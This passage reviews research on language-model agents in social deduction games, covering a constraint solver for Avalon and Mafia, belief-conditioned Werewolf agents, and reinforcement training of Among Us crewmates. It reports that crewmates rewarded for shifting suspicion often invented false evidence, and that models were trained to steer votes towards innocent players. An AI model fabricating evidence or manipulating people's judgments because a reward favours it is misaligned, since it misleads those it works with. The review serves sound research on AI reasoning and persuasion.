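Assertions are explicit claims, such as "I am Percival" (another loyal role), and have a large weight, w. Hypotheses are weaker hints. In the version with fixed weights, a vote for a team adds 0.1 to the scores of assignments in which a member is loyal, a vote against it adds 0.2 to those in which a member is a spy, and choosing a team adds 0.5 to those in which all its members are loyal. Another version calculates the weights from how much each hint would reduce the uncertainty about roles. Dividing each assignment's score by the total gives its probability.

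CSP4SDG's weights do not depend on the voter's role, so the method does not apply Bayes' rule with a behaviour model. If an assignment makes Player 2 a spy, Player 2's vote against a team should count differently than a loyal player's vote, but CSP4SDG treats both as sincere suspicion.

Xu and colleagues tested the system without dialogue on AvalonLogs, a collection of 12,699 human games. The scores below are the average probability assigned to each player's exact role, which is harder to infer than their side. An outsider knows only the public record.

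| Method | Six players: outsider | Six players: ordinary loyal player | Nine players: outsider | Nine players: ordinary loyal player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solver, hard constraints only | 0.290 | 0.390 | 0.302 | 0.348 |
| Solver, all constraints | 0.326 | 0.419 | 0.360 | 0.403 |
| Language model alone | 0.283 | 0.290 | 0.280 | 0.291 |
| Language model shown the solver's results | 0.289 | 0.389 | 0.301 | 0.347 |

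The outsider columns give the fairest comparison. The language model scored almost the same whether it was an outsider or a loyal player, although a loyal player knows their own role. The model may have ignored this information, or the prompt may have left it out, since Xu and colleagues say the prompt contained only the chat and public events. From the outsider's position, the full solver scored 4 points higher than the model with six players and 8 points higher with nine. This is direct evidence that structured calculation extracts more information from actions than a prompted model does, though even the solver extracted little.

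The last row shows that the language model added nothing. Its prompt was supposed to include the full solver's results, but its scores are within 0.001 of those from the solver with hard constraints only. Either it discarded all the soft evidence or it was given the wrong table and copied it. In a separate test on Mafia games with dialogue, the solver identified every role from a mafia member's position, since knowing one's partners determines the answer. The language model was given this correct answer but still assigned the true roles an average probability of only 0.89.

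Xu and colleagues attribute such results to a conceptual limitation that larger models will not overcome. They compared five models on games with dialogue, and the larger ones did little better. But none of the five was a reasoning model, and DeepSeek-R1, which is one, nearly matched GRAIL without any added calculation. The comparison supports the narrower conclusion that models are poor at eliminating combinations of roles when they answer without extended reasoning.

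### Agents that receive beliefs but need not follow them

GRAIL's actions follow directly from its beliefs. In *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games*, a program calculates role beliefs and puts them into the prompt, but a DeepSeek model decides what to do. The game is Werewolf with nine players, three of them werewolves. After each claim, vote or death, the program updates the log-odds of each role:

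change in log-odds = weight of the evidence × its direction × credibility of its source

The researchers set these numbers by hand. Claims made in discussion count as evidence, so the test does not measure inference from actions alone. It is useful because the researchers varied who received the beliefs.

| Who received beliefs | Games | Village side wins | Actions that matched the top suspect |
|---|---|---|---|
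| Nobody | 200 | 20.5% | – |
| Everyone | 200 | 39.0% | 21% |
| Village side only | 150 | 25.3% | 37% |
| Werewolves only | 150 | 31.3% | 9% |

Giving beliefs to the werewolves alone raised the village side's win rate by 11 points, compared with only about 5 points, roughly one standard error, when the villagers alone received them. This suggests that knowing better whom to suspect does not explain why the villagers won more. The extra text may have made the werewolves play worse, but the researchers consider the mechanism unresolved.

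The 21% match across all players understates how closely villagers' choices followed their beliefs, because it includes werewolves, whose top suspects are usually their own partners. When only the village side had beliefs, 37% of actions matched, compared with about 12% expected from picking one of the eight other players at random. But villagers without the beliefs might have chosen many of the same suspects from the same evidence, and the researchers did not report that comparison.

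One clear change was in how the Witch, a village role that can poison one player, used its poison. Without beliefs, the Witch poisoned someone in 29 of 200 games and hit an innocent player 22 times. With beliefs, this fell to 11 games and 4 innocent victims. The Witch became more cautious but did not find more werewolves, poisoning seven in both cases.

Stronger instructions to follow the beliefs raised the match rate only from 25% to 28%. The village side won 36% of games instead of 41%, a difference that could easily be due to chance with 80 games in each condition. The researchers suggest that the top suspect was often barely more suspicious than the next. They propose testing whether the content of the beliefs matters by giving agents scrambled beliefs in the same format, but they have not yet done so.

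Agents may also benefit from keeping their own beliefs about who holds which role. In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, instructing agents to maintain these beliefs explicitly raised the village side's win rate in Werewolf by 1 to 9 points for all five models tested. The gain could come from better inference or from more reasoning before each action.

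### Training a model to name the impostor

The second route changes the language model's parameters. In *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained crewmates for a text version of Among Us with four crewmates and one impostor. They used RWKV, an open language model, mostly the 1.5-billion-parameter version.

Rewarding crewmates only for winning and completing tasks teaches them little about roles, because a crewmate can vote correctly and lose, or vote wrongly and win. Sarkar and colleagues therefore added two training signals. Before the discussion and after each message, the program asks every living crewmate whom it would vote for and records the probability it gives to each player. The first signal, for listening, penalises a low probability for the true impostor:

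listening loss = −log(probability given to the true impostor)

A crewmate that gives the impostor a probability of 0.25 has a loss of 1.39, and at 0.8 the loss falls to 0.22. The second signal, for speaking, rewards a message by how far it moves the crewmates towards the truth:

speaking reward = B after the message − B before it

B is the sum of the probabilities that living crewmates assign to the true impostor. If three crewmates' probabilities rise from 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6, B rises from 0.9 to 1.5 and the speaker earns a reward of 0.6.

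The untrained model won less than 20% of its games, and so did a version with 7 billion parameters. Training on the game's own rewards helped, but these agents were poor at identifying impostors. Even when they started from a model that had already learned to identify impostors, they soon went back to voting for everyone with equal probability. Adding the listening loss raised the win rate sharply, and adding the speaking reward raised it a little further, to twice that of agents trained without either signal.

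The best evidence about inferring roles from actions comes from a model trained only to listen. In its training games, players acted at random and the untrained model generated the conversation, which was mostly unfocused. Training raised its accuracy at naming the impostor from 20% to 62%, compared with 33% for a random guess among three other living players. Model size made little difference after training. A model with 169 million parameters reached 60%, and one with 7 billion reached 65%.

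These agents probably inferred roles mainly from what they had seen, such as a killing or a player leaving the room with the body. But impostors that act at random do not avoid witnesses, so this evidence was unusually plain. The conversation also gave some clues. In one sample discussion, an impostor says it hopes "to remain the Imposter". Sarkar and colleagues did not separately report the answers given before anyone spoke, which would have isolated inference from actions.

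The speaking reward depends only on whether listeners shift their suspicion towards the real impostor, so a false statement is rewarded as much as a true one with the same effect. As a side effect, crewmates often invented evidence against the impostor. The group's better detection in this setting therefore does not mean that its members' statements became more reliable.

### Reading and influence trained separately

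*Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* gives the clearest comparison of the two skills. In reinforcement fine-tuning, a model makes several attempts, each attempt is scored, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Training was unstable when the score depended only on whether the player's side won. In Werewolf, for example, the win rate peaked at about 88% but fell back to 38%.

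The researchers then trained models on narrower tasks. In the reading tasks, a model infers each player's side in Avalon or identifies the werewolves in Werewolf. In the first of two influence tasks, it plays the Minion, a human ally of the werewolves, and tries to direct votes towards an innocent player of its choice. In the second, it speaks once about a proposed Avalon team to persuade the group to approve or reject it. The table gives the gains from early to late training, in percentage points.

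| Model | Reading: Avalon sides | Reading: werewolves | Influence: directing votes | Influence: team approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23 | 19 | 11.8 | 21.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 6 | 18 | 3.2 | 12.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 8 | 11 | 2.1 | 10.6 |
| GLM-4-9B | 11 | 21 | 5.8 | 18.1 |
| DeepSeek-7B | no final result | 9 | 28.7 | 16.3 |

Both skills improved in every model with a final result. The researchers describe the gains in reading as more reliable. They were more reliable than the gains in directing votes, where three of the five models gained less than 6 points, but team approval improved about as much as reading did. However, the scores measure different things, so a 10-point gain in one column is not equivalent to a 10-point gain in another.

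The team-approval task is also a sound measure of influence because the same agents vote before and after reading the trained model's message. More of them changed their votes in the intended direction after the model was trained.

The reading results suggest that models can learn to accumulate evidence, although Shindo and colleagues concluded from SocialGrid that language models cannot accumulate evidence about behaviour. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell as an Avalon game went on, from about 58% at the first mission to 48% at the second and 41% at the third. After training, its accuracy at these missions was 71%, 85% and 80%. The transcripts include discussion, so repeating the task with the discussion deleted would show how much of this gain comes from reading actions.

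In a final experiment, one model controlled the whole village side and earned rewards for both skills. Its win rate in nine-player Werewolf rose from about 10% to at least 95%. Its reading of other players improved early in training and then fluctuated while the win rate kept rising, so the later gains probably came more from coordinated voting than from better inference. Evaluators who did not know which games came from the trained model rated this reading at 2.25 out of 5, up from 1.35 before training. The published analysis suggests that a language model supplied some of these ratings.

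### New opponents and new games

Unlike hard constraints, a learned behaviour model may not hold against every opponent. The nine-player Werewolf agents kept winning when other models played the werewolves. Across nine opponents, with 100 games each, their win rate ranged from 72% (against Kimi-K2.5) to 96% (against Qwen3-4B). Their F1 for identifying werewolves ranged from 0.52 to 0.64 and was lowest against Kimi-K2.5. The study does not report results for the untrained model against the same opponents, so the size of the gain against each one is unknown.

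None of those werewolves had learned to exploit the trained agents. Sarkar and colleagues tested the harder case, in which opponents can learn to do so, by alternately training impostors against their crewmates and crewmates against the new impostors. The crewmates' win rate settled between 51% and 56%. The impostors learned to accuse others in the same style as crewmates, and crewmates who had not seen the killing sometimes believed them.

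In earlier versions of the training, all the crewmates learned together. They sometimes learned to say nothing and vote out whoever spoke, which was the impostor. In other runs they stayed in the starting room and voted out anyone who left. Both strategies won nearly every game at first, but an impostor that knew about them could avoid detection by copying the crewmates. Sarkar and colleagues prevented such strategies by keeping one crewmate's behaviour fixed, so the others could not rely on a shared habit.

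GRAIL's network learned from human games and then worked well against AI spies, which it had never encountered. The AI spies were easier to read than the humans it had trained on, which weakens the evidence that its behaviour model is robust. Rahimirad and colleagues did not test it against spies trained to look innocent to the network. Such spies could learn which votes and missions lower its estimate that they are spies, and the only hard constraint in the graph, the number of spies, would do little to stop them.

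Transfer between games is untested, so there is no evidence yet that a model trained to find werewolves would be any better at finding spies in Avalon. The fine-tuning experiments covered several games, but the researchers trained and evaluated the models on each game separately. When Sarkar and colleagues changed the map, the number of tasks and the number of players, the trained crewmates kept their advantage, but the game was still Among Us. CSP4SDG handles both Avalon and Mafia because people wrote the constraints for each.
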